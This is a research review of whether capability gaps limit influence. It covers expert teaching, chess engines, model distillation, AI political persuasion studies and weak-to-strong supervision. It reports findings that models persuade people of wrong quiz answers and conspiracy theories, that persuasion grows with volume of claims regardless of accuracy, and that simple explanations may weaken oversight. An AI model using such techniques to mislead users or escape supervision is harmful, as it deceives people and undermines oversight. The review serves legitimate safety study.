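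Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, found that people who know more are bad at predicting the judgments of people who know less. They called this problem the curse of knowledge. They were testing an assumption economists have usually made, that better-informed people can predict these judgments. The assumption seems almost true by definition, because someone who knows everything you know, plus one extra fact, should be able to set the fact aside and work out what you would think.

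They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students later saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. Some of them earned a dollar for every guess within 10% of it. They should have ignored the actual earnings, but their guesses leaned toward them. Camerer and colleagues measured this with a number $w$:

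$$\text{guess} = w \times \text{actual earnings} + (1-w) \times \text{first group's prediction}.$$

If the first group predicted $3.00 and the company earned $4.00, a guess of $3.40 gives $w = 0.4$. Someone who ignored the actual figure would have a $w$ of zero, and someone who thought everybody had predicted it would have a $w$ of one.

The report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, shows how the bias could arise. It said that an acquisition had reduced 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and should have a smaller effect in 1980. Earnings then rose by 29 cents. The sentence about the acquisition looks like an obvious clue to readers who know about this rise, but other readers could easily pass over it.

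Students who hadn't seen the actual earnings guessed the first group's average prediction without consistent bias, so seeing the earnings caused the bias in the others. Telling people the right answer after each guess made no difference, although only 13 people received this feedback. When students traded an asset whose value depended on the first group's predictions, their bias was about half as large. The less biased students traded slightly more often, so the others may have learned from the prices. An expert explaining something to one other person doesn't have a market to correct his bias.

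The curse of knowledge can also protect people who know less. Camerer and colleagues suggest that someone selling a faulty product may lower the price because he can't quite believe that the buyer doesn't see the fault. This bias may therefore make people worse at cheating as well as at explaining things. An AI system without it could be better than people at explaining and at cheating.

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) offers an explanation other than self-centeredness for why knowledgeable people struggle to imagine not knowing something. In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions and learned the correct answers. For each question, they also estimated what percentage of other students would know the answer without having studied it. They went through the whole list three times.

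The students' own score rose from 43% to 88%, but their average estimate of other students' scores rose only from 53% to 57%. The true figure was 44%, so they overestimated others from the start, but they showed little sign of assuming that others had learned the answers too.

They did get worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. In the first round, students who got a question wrong, or had to think about it a long time, could take this as a sign that others would find it hard. By the third round they knew nearly all the answers and needed about four seconds for each instead of eleven, so they could infer much less from their own experience. In a later experiment, Tullis and Feder got people to rely less on their own knowledge, but the participants' estimates didn't improve.

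The decline is small, and a student who learned an answer a few minutes ago isn't an expert. But the explanation affects what might help. A reminder to think of the listener might be enough if experts were just inconsiderate, but experts who have lost the cues they once used to judge difficulty need information about the listener.

In 1999, Pamela Hinds asked experts, people of intermediate skill and beginners to predict how long beginners would take to do an unfamiliar task on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) report in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* that the experts' predictions were less accurate than those of people with intermediate skill. The experts expected the task to be easier for beginners than it was.

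According to the blog of OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, the experts divided the task into the same number of steps as beginners did. So they seem to have known what a beginner had to do but not how hard each step would be. OpenSesame also reports that Hinds asked the experts to remember their own first attempts and gave them a list of problems that beginners run into, but neither helped.

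So people who are slightly ahead of a beginner may understand the beginner better than people who are far ahead. This fits the idea of a limited comprehension range, but Simonton describes listeners who can't follow the speaker, whereas the problem for Hinds's experts was picturing the listener. An expert with this problem may talk over people's heads even when they could easily follow a better explanation.

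### Beginners who teach beginners

Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, studied how experts and beginners taught novices to wire an electronic circuit. Experts gave more abstract and advanced instructions than beginners did, and fewer concrete ones. In a second study, novices wired the circuit better and reported fewer problems with the instructions when those instructions came from beginners rather than experts.

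But when the novices moved on to a different task with circuits, the ones who had learned from experts did better. Hinds and colleagues think the experts' abstract ideas, which got in the way at first, helped people apply what they had learned to something new. For example, a beginner might tell you to connect the red wire to the third post, which only helps if the circuit has a third post. An expert might tell you that the current needs a complete path back to the battery, which is less useful at first but true of every circuit.

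The results of the second task suggest that the novices had understood more of the experts' instructions than their first attempts showed. A researcher who tested only the first task would have concluded that a wider gap makes someone a worse teacher. Any study that measures influence by whether people immediately do what a more capable speaker suggests could make a similar mistake, because an explanation may be of little immediate use but help a great deal later.

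The experiment also shows that even a single listener may not have one best explanation. Someone whose printer has stopped working an hour before a deadline wants the beginner's kind of instruction, while someone who looks after a school's printers would be better off with the expert's. An adviser therefore has to know what the listener wants to do with the answer as well as what the listener already knows.

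### Experts who know who is listening

Experts often don't check whether laypeople understand them. *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2004) describes a 1981 study in which computer advisers talked to their clients face to face. The advisers rarely asked what a client already knew or checked whether the client was following, and many clients didn't understand the advice.

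Noticing a misunderstanding isn't always enough to correct it. *Diagnosis and repair*, a paper on online medical counseling by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, points to two weaknesses that earlier research had found in advisers and tutors. They generally don't notice how a layperson's understanding differs from the correct account. When they do notice, they tend to state the correct information without explaining what is wrong with the layperson's idea. For example, a patient who thinks antibiotics cure colds may hear that viruses cause colds and go on believing that antibiotics cure them.

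Experts can explain things better if someone tells them about the listener. *Internet Experts’ Planning of Explanations for Laypersons* reports an experiment in which internet experts rated how fully they would cover various concepts when explaining a topic such as the World Wide Web. Their ratings depended mostly on the concepts, but they also took account of what the listener knew and wanted. The experts only planned their explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have understood them.

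Wittwer and colleagues tested real explanations by pairing 60 advanced computer science students, who acted as experts, with 60 psychology and humanities students, who acted as clients of a computer helpdesk. Each pair communicated by typing from separate rooms. Every client asked the same six questions, such as why Internet Explorer printed only one of the several parts of a web page, and could write back as often as they liked. Clients wrote down what they knew about each question before and after the conversation, so the researchers could measure what they had learned.

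A third of the experts saw a form with four ratings of their client, based on tests the client had taken earlier. Two ratings covered the client's general knowledge of computers and of the internet, and the other two showed whether the client understood two technical terms relevant to the question. Another third saw a form that looked the same but showed ratings drawn at random from those of earlier clients. The rest saw no form.

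The random form helped less than the real one, which suggests that experts need more than a reminder that the other person is a layperson. The real form enabled experts to adapt to the particular client, which required accurate ratings. This may be why a list of common beginners' problems, which described beginners in general, didn't help Hinds's experts.

An earlier experiment by Nückles and Stürz used clients' ratings of their own knowledge instead of test results. Clients whose experts saw the ratings learned significantly more than clients whose experts didn't, and wrote back half as often. *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons* (Wittwer, 2005) reports further experiments with the same setup, in which correct information about the client again led to more learning and fewer follow-up questions. Experts communicated worse when they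 overestimated or underestimated what the client knew. Simplifying as much as possible is therefore not a safe policy. Explaining what a browser is to someone who already knows teaches them nothing, and may take the place of information the client needs.

The four ratings made a difference, which is encouraging because they contain very little information. A chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year could know far more about that person than the helpdesk experts knew about their clients. On this evidence, the chatbot has a good chance of explaining things to that person better than a human expert who has just met them.

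But the gap in these experiments was modest. The experts were students, their clients got more than half of the questions right on an average test of general computer knowledge, and the subject was web browsers. The experiments show that ordinary experts could explain things much better, but not how far that improvement would go if the expert were much more capable or the subject much harder.

### Explanations that are too easy

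Simplifying a scientific text can also make laypeople too confident that they can judge its claims. The psychologists Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues call this the easiness effect. In an experiment published in 2017, they gave laypeople real articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgment of them, and felt less need to rely on an expert.

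This is partly reasonable, because a reader who can follow the reasons for a claim has better grounds for believing it than one who can't. But an article for the public usually leaves out the details a specialist would use to find fault with a study, such as how the researchers chose their patients, and readers won't notice that those details are missing.

Simpler language can make what Goldman calls an esoteric statement understandable, but it doesn't give a novice a way to check it. A layperson can easily understand "The drug halves the risk of a stroke" but still has no way to find out whether it's true. Simplifying also removes a useful warning, because someone who can't understand a paper knows that he isn't in a position to judge it.

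The easiness effect counts against Antonakis and colleagues' argument that very intelligent leaders who simplify may still lose influence, because readers of the simpler articles were more persuaded. Reading an article is different from working for a leader, but simplifying seems to help when a speaker mainly wants people to accept a claim.

Explaining things simply doesn't necessarily make a speaker easier to oversee. An easy explanation can make a false claim as agreeable as a true one, and leave people more willing to decide between them without help. If a very capable AI system became better at putting things simply, its users could feel that they understood its recommendations while losing the habit of asking anyone else. A test of whether people understand a system would therefore have to include some bad recommendations to see whether they reject them, because asking them whether the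 explanation was clear wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Chess programs as partners and teachers

Chess lets researchers study much larger gaps, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI (2024)*, by Karim Hamade and colleagues, tests whether such a program makes a good teammate for a weak one. The experiments used two forms of chess in which partners share a side. In one, a coin toss before each move determines which partner plays it. In the other, known as hand and brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with a piece of that type.

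Ordinary chess engines turned out to be poor partners because they look for the move that would be best if strong play followed, and ignore the chance that a teammate may follow it with weak moves. Hamade and colleagues built engines that accounted for this in three ways. Although these engines were weaker at normal chess, teams that included them beat teams that included a top engine based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself.

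A simple example shows how a weaker player can be a better partner. Suppose one move guarantees a win, but only if the team finds the single right reply on each of its next four turns. The strong partner always finds it, and the weak partner finds it 60% of the time. If a coin toss decides which partner plays each turn, the team has an 80% chance of getting each reply right and a 41% chance of getting all four. A quieter move that gives the team a 55% chance of winning whatever happens next is better. An engine that calculates as if it will play every turn itself will choose the first move, which it rates as a certain win.

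The strong engine in these games adapted to its partner, without any explanation, by choosing positions the partner could handle. Simonton's theory leaves out this way around the comprehension problem. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe a pill taken once a day instead of a slightly better one taken four times a day. An AI chief executive built like these engines, unlike the one in Barak and Edelman's example, would choose a strategy that the company's board could understand and its staff could carry out, even if it was second best on paper.

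The partners in the experiment were all programs, so the result isn't evidence about how people would get along with such an engine. People also change their behavior when they realize that a partner is making allowances for them. But the result shows that a system can be good at a task without being good at working with a weaker partner. A system that developers have trained only for the task may have very little skill at the other, though this doesn't show whether they could train it for both.

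In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess concepts that AlphaZero had discovered. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so some of its concepts might be new to human players. It can't explain them in words, so the researchers looked for them in the patterns of activity inside the program, then found chess positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions and saw what AlphaZero would have played. All four improved when they then tried new positions based on the same concepts.

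This is some of the best evidence that a very wide gap needn't prevent teaching. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and the program they learned from would beat any of them almost every time. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things that humans don't yet know but can understand.

The study tested only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle. The researchers also kept only the concepts they could teach to another chess program from examples. That makes sense if the goal is to help grandmasters, but it excluded the concepts that were hardest to pass on. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show what fraction.

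The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world. The same positions would probably have meant nothing to someone who had learned the rules last week. The gap between AlphaZero and this beginner would be wider, but it seems more natural to put his failure down to how little chess he knows, since he wouldn't get much out of a grandmaster's explanation of the positions either.

### Large models that teach small ones

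To get models that are cheap to run, AI developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. Ordinary training text shows the student only which word came next, whereas a teacher can supply a probability for every possible word, which is much more informative. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give 95% to "Canberra", 3% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana".

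One would expect a better teacher to produce a better student, and up to a point it does. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws (2025)*, by Busbridge and colleagues, making the teacher too capable eventually makes the student worse. They measure performance by a model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next word. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall:

$$L_{\text{student}} = L_{\text{teacher}} + \text{shortfall}.$$

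A student's loss is its teacher's loss plus the gap between them. A better teacher has a lower loss, but past some point the gap grows by more than the teacher's loss falls. In an invented example, a student that falls 0.1 short of a teacher with a loss of 2.3 ends up at 2.4. If the same student falls 0.4 short of a better teacher with a loss of 2.1, it ends up at 2.5.

The turning point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would have reached by learning from ordinary text without a teacher. The relevant gap is therefore in learning ability, which depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. The formula also implies that a student with unlimited capacity and data could match any teacher, so a student's shortfall reflects its own limits as well as its distance from the teacher.

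*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models (2023)* had earlier proposed a rule based on size alone. In experiments with two families of older language models, the best teacher was about two and a half times as large as the student, so a student with one billion parameters would learn best from a teacher with about 2.5 billion. The exact ratio depends on how the distillation is done, and the students in these experiments, unlike most, were cut-down copies of their teachers.

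The pattern looks much like Simonton's. Influence peaks at a certain gap in ability and declines beyond it, and a more able student learns best from a more able teacher. This evidence is also much cleaner than the ratings of managers. Researchers can give the same student a series of different teachers, so they don't have to worry that the cleverest teachers also have the worst social skills.

But in ordinary distillation, the teacher model gives every student the same probabilities to copy, whatever the student's capacity. A small student may therefore use up its limited capacity on fine distinctions that are useful only to a large model.

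*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners (2025)* gives some idea of what happens when the teaching material changes. The students, models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, learned from worked solutions that teacher models wrote. One comparison used two teachers with 32 billion parameters each. The first writes very long chains of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, rechecks it and starts again. The second writes short, direct solutions.

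The smallest students, with three billion parameters or fewer, didn't reliably benefit from the long solutions and often did better with the short ones. They also didn't reliably learn more from a teacher with 72 billion parameters than from one with three billion. Larger students did benefit from longer reasoning and stronger teachers. Small students learned less from one of the two 32-billion-parameter teachers than from the other. Because the teachers were the same size, the difference is more likely due to how that teacher wrote out its reasoning.

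The remedy was to mix the two kinds of material. Small students learned more from a combination of long and short solutions, or of solutions from large and small teachers, than from either alone. The difficult material did help them, then, once they had enough easy material to go with it. Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed another remedy in 2019, which was to train a medium-sized model on the large one and then let the medium-sized model teach the small one.

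Students can also be more capable than their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) cites a finding by Busbridge and colleagues that a strong student starts to copy a weak teacher's mistakes if it sees too many of the teacher's answers.

### Lessons that have no simple version

A strong teacher can always imitate a weaker one. If small student models learn best from short solutions, developers can ask a large model for short solutions or select the shortest ones it has already written. An expert in wiring could give the same instructions as a beginner. So a stronger teacher who knows the student and is willing to adapt should do at least as well with any lesson a weaker teacher could give. A wide gap should cause lasting trouble only with material that no weaker teacher could teach.

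Most of these failures therefore happened because the stronger party acted by default, without adjusting to the weaker one. Hinds's phone experts never got to watch the beginners they were making predictions about. The helpdesk experts improved once they had four facts about the client, and small models improved once they had a better mix of solutions. The ordinary chess engines were bad partners because nobody had built them to be good ones. The decline in *Distillation Scaling Laws* is the most convincing case of a capability gap causing harm, but it too comes from a teacher that treats every student alike.

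The expert wiring instructors are harder to classify. They presumably knew they were teaching beginners, and their pupils still had more trouble with the first task than pupils taught by other beginners. But the task was well within their reach, since people taught by beginners wire circuits successfully.

To show that no adapting could repair a failure, a study would need a teacher who knew the listener well, had plenty of time and tried many explanations, and a listener who still failed a test that slightly abler listeners passed. None of these studies had that design. The grandmasters came closest to being such listeners, but they did learn.

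Failures like this must exist, because nobody can teach algebra to a dog. The obstacle is the dog's own ability, and it would be just as great if the teacher were only a little cleverer than the dog. If some ideas are beyond all human beings, as Yampolskiy believes, they are beyond us no matter who discovers them. A more capable AI system would matter because it would discover more of these ideas and might base more of its decisions on them.

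Long before that point, people will run out of time. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, but it takes them years. A company board that has to approve a strategy by Friday can't spend three years on the theory behind it, even if its AI adviser is a superb teacher. The board can ask for a simple version, but if its members are like the readers of popular science articles, it will leave them too confident that they can judge the strategy themselves.

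## Does persuasion grow with the capability of the model?

If a large capability gap makes people harder to influence, a chatbot should become less persuasive as it becomes more capable, at least past some point. Researchers can test this by giving thousands of people the same task and changing only the model.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated their agreement again. The model's effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

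Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Grok-3, which took roughly 64,000 times as much compute to train.

Part of this could come from the further training companies give a model after the main training run to make it useful in conversation. Their methods differ and are mostly secret, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of openly available models identical further training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 points. The largest had used about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, so the fitted line implies a difference of almost seven points between them.

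A curve that could have leveled off or turned down didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line. On that line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so equal gains require larger and larger increases in compute. According to the version published in *Science*, the leading models of the time moved people by 10.6 points. Doubling that through compute alone would take more than four million times as much compute.

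### An apparent downturn

The results for the companies' own models look different. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1, although GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably took about five and twelve times as much compute to train as GPT-4o. This could be taken for Simonton's decline.

But an earlier version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, reached only 8.6 points. The two versions are thought to be the same size and differ in their further training. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The effect of further training is therefore large enough to explain why Grok-3 did worse than a smaller model.

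*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. As a group, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Leading models again differed in persuasiveness, but this doesn't show that persuasiveness declines with capability, since the companies also train their models differently.

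Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, and had the chatbot send the reply with the highest predicted effect out of at least twelve. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models. The effect of the smaller one, which has eight billion parameters, rose from about six points to about nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

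Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite about which training works. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues. An eight-billion-parameter model became more persuasive after training on examples of arguments, but further training on which arguments people had found more convincing added nothing. GPT-4, a much larger model, was no more persuasive than a neutral text. These participants only read texts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, so the two studies may not conflict.

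The effects of training and capability are hard to separate, because further training is one of the main ways developers make a model more capable. The newer GPT-4o may have been more persuasive partly because it was better in general. The small model that picked the best of twelve replies is a clearer case, because the procedure made it better at persuading but not at mathematics or programming. A system can therefore gain influence over people without being far more capable than them in general.

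### Many claims, some of them false

The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, and the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to listen at length before arguing, or to appeal to the person's moral values, was less effective than giving it no strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

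Adapting the argument to the individual, using information about their politics and reasons, added only 0.4 points. This is some evidence against the view that a very capable system will persuade people by modeling them. But the models in these experiments may not have been good enough at using the information, and even without it, they could respond to whatever the person wrote.

The extra claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with the same further training, so the lower accuracy doesn't look like a direct effect of size.

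The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make things up, it said more false things but convinced no more people. In the most persuasive conditions, the models moved people by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate. A more likely explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model asked for 25 facts in a short conversation runs out of good ones.

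### AI against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the leading models with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, who didn't know whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, the subject was one of ten UK policies, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

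The human persuaders were skilled or experienced, and the best in each group could win £1,000. The researchers held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

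| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they wrote more and made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results could have been due to chance. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

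People of the same type differed surprisingly little in how persuasive they were, with an estimated standard deviation of only 0.7 points after allowing for chance. AI's lead over the elite debaters was more than six times that, but still just 4.6 points out of 100. Fourteen minutes of typing to a stranger may leave little room for skill to matter, which would explain how the gap could be very large in standard deviations while the difference in influence was modest.

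In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation about Save the Children and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

### What the advantage consists of

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

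So the experts lost to an AI that could write faster, and there is little sign that it had deeper insight into people. Even the tie may overstate the AI's persuasiveness, since its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. But the AI was still instructed to persuade by providing information, which may be a poor strategy when limited to fifty words at a time, so a model trained to be brief might have won.

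The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across types of persuader, human and AI, the number of claims predicted almost all of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims predicted them less well. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The AI had much less effect when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, so facts matter. But asking it to be brief cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation without detectably reducing its effect.

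The two results may still be compatible. Suppose persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, so that going from 10 to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. Cutting 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points in the debaters' experiment. At the same rate, cutting 26 to 18 would cost

$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln(26/18)}{\ln(37/12)} \approx 1.4 \text{ points},$$

which is just within the range that *Just the Facts* couldn't rule out. If this is right, writing ever faster will bring smaller and smaller gains, and a future system would need some other advantage to pull much further ahead.

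### Persuading people of things that are false

Opinions about policy can't be scored as right or wrong, so a change of 10 points could mean that people learned something or that the model misled them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Their partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

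People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. Claude's advantage over the human was therefore about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

A more persuasive adviser can leave people worse off when they can't tell whether to trust it. Based on these figures, if half the advice were true and half false, quiz takers would get about 75% of the questions right with a human partner and 71% with Claude. Claude's true advice helped more than the humans' did, but not enough to make up for the extra mistakes its false advice caused. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not, so people seem to have learned some caution.

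In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could both raise and lower belief in the theory. Arguing against it was not consistently more persuasive, although it did produce more large changes of mind. When a model had raised someone's belief, a later correction could reverse the effect. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

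This last result is hard to reconcile with the finding that false claims added no persuasion in political arguments. The results may differ because many true facts support each side of a housing policy question, while someone arguing that the moon landings were faked soon has to make false claims.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot

Researchers paid people to have all of these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

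Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument about politics.

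This is also some evidence against the idea that daily use alone gives a system influence. It is a weaker test of the argument about a politician and her trusted adviser, because the politician asks her adviser what to do and has seen its warnings come true. The chatbot could argue only when a user happened to raise the subject, and users had no particular reason to rely on it for economic policy.

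Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments haven't appeared in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive models. Some successful persuasion would be hard to detect, especially if those behind it wanted to hide it. But campaigns that could move voters by 10 points would probably be winning elections they were expected to lose.

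The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer showed its influence when they got a new £1 to divide about four and a half months later.

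A more capable model might do little to overcome these limits. It could argue better once a conversation had started, but someone who doesn't want to discuss tax policy can still close the window.

### Whether the audience's level matters

These experiments don't quite test the effect of capability gaps. When a better model persuades the same people more, both the model's ability and the gap between it and the audience have grown, so we can't tell which mattered. To separate the two, we would also have to vary the audience.

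Suppose $P$ is the persuader's ability, $A$ is the audience's, and influence is greatest when the gap between them is $g$. A simple version of Simonton's idea would then reduce influence by $c(P-A-g)^2$, where $c$ is some positive number. Multiplying this out gives several terms that depend on $P$ or $A$ alone, which could just as well reflect the fact that some persuaders are better than others and some audiences more stubborn. Only one term involves both:

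$$-c(P-A-g)^2 = 2cPA + \text{terms in } P \text{ or } A \text{ alone}.$$

A more able persuader should have a bigger advantage over a weaker one when the audience is more able. With the least able listeners, the advantage should shrink or even reverse, because they would struggle to follow the stronger persuader's arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether AI's lead over human persuaders depended on 14 characteristics of the audience. Only people's starting opinion and their knowledge of the issue made a significant difference. Knowledge had the opposite effect to the one Simonton predicted. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of knowledge and 5.4 points among people three quarters of the way up.

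The difference is small, and knowing about an issue isn't the same as being able to follow an argument. A person who has read a lot about rent control has already heard many of the AI's 37 claims, so the AI has less new information to give them. Still, if the less informed half of the audience had been unable to follow the AI's arguments, its lead should have been smallest among them.

Seeming remote from listeners can make a speaker more persuasive, at least on questions where little is at stake. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. People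 might still resist a remote speaker on more important questions, even if they understand every word.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 political issues tested. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference to conversations about conspiracy theories. Neither study suggests that people objected to the AI for being too capable.

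### Models that persuade other models

Researchers can easily vary both the persuader and the audience when both are models. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, Roy (2025) had models play convincers and skeptics with invented backgrounds and measured how much the skeptics' beliefs changed. Among four Qwen models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, the most effective persuader was mid-sized. This is the only persuasion result here that resembles Simonton's peak.

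This evidence is weak. With only four model sizes, one model that happens to be good or bad at the task can create a peak. The measure of belief change, Jensen–Shannon divergence, shows how much a skeptic's answers shifted but not in which direction, so a convincer that moved skeptics away from its position could also get a high score.

The averages are also hard to compare because each Qwen model argued against the others in the family. The largest model faced only smaller skeptics, and the smallest faced only larger ones. If the largest model were unusually easy to persuade, this would raise the average of every convincer except the largest, which would then look like a worse persuader even if all four were equally good. Comparing how two convincers did against the same skeptic would avoid this.

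Even a solid result of this kind might not apply to people. Roy used models as skeptics because human participants would have taken too much time and money, and assumed that models trained on human writing have roughly human beliefs. But a small model that fails to follow a long argument may respond differently from a person who can't follow it either. The person might get bored, feel stupid or assume that the speaker must be competent.

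There seems to be no equivalent experiment on people. It would need several models of increasing ability, all given the same further training, and people who had already taken a test of reasoning ability. Every model would argue with people at every level of ability, about a topic none of the people had studied. The researchers would have to limit the length and speed of the replies, or the strongest model might win just by writing more. They would then check whether, as in the equation, the best persuader for less able people is a weaker model than the best persuader for more able people.

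To test whether a wide gap makes persuasion fail, at least some of the models would also need to rely on reasoning that part of the audience finds too difficult. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study mostly gave people facts about familiar policies, and an ordinary adult can understand a statistic about hospital waiting times whether or not it is true. A system can be far better than its audience at finding and delivering such facts without saying anything the audience can't follow.

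## Can a strong model be trained by a much weaker supervisor?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. The method works as long as people can tell, but a future system might write a million lines of code that nobody can evaluate. Its overseers would have to train it with judgments that are often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system.

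Their experiment starts with questions whose right answers the researchers know. They train the small model on half of the questions and answers, then have it label the other half, which it does with some mistakes. The large model trains on these labels, with nothing to show which ones are wrong. Finally, the researchers train a second copy of the large model on right answers to measure the ceiling, which is how well it can do with perfect supervision.

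A large model that simply copied its supervisor would do no better than the supervisor. If it does better, Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}.$$

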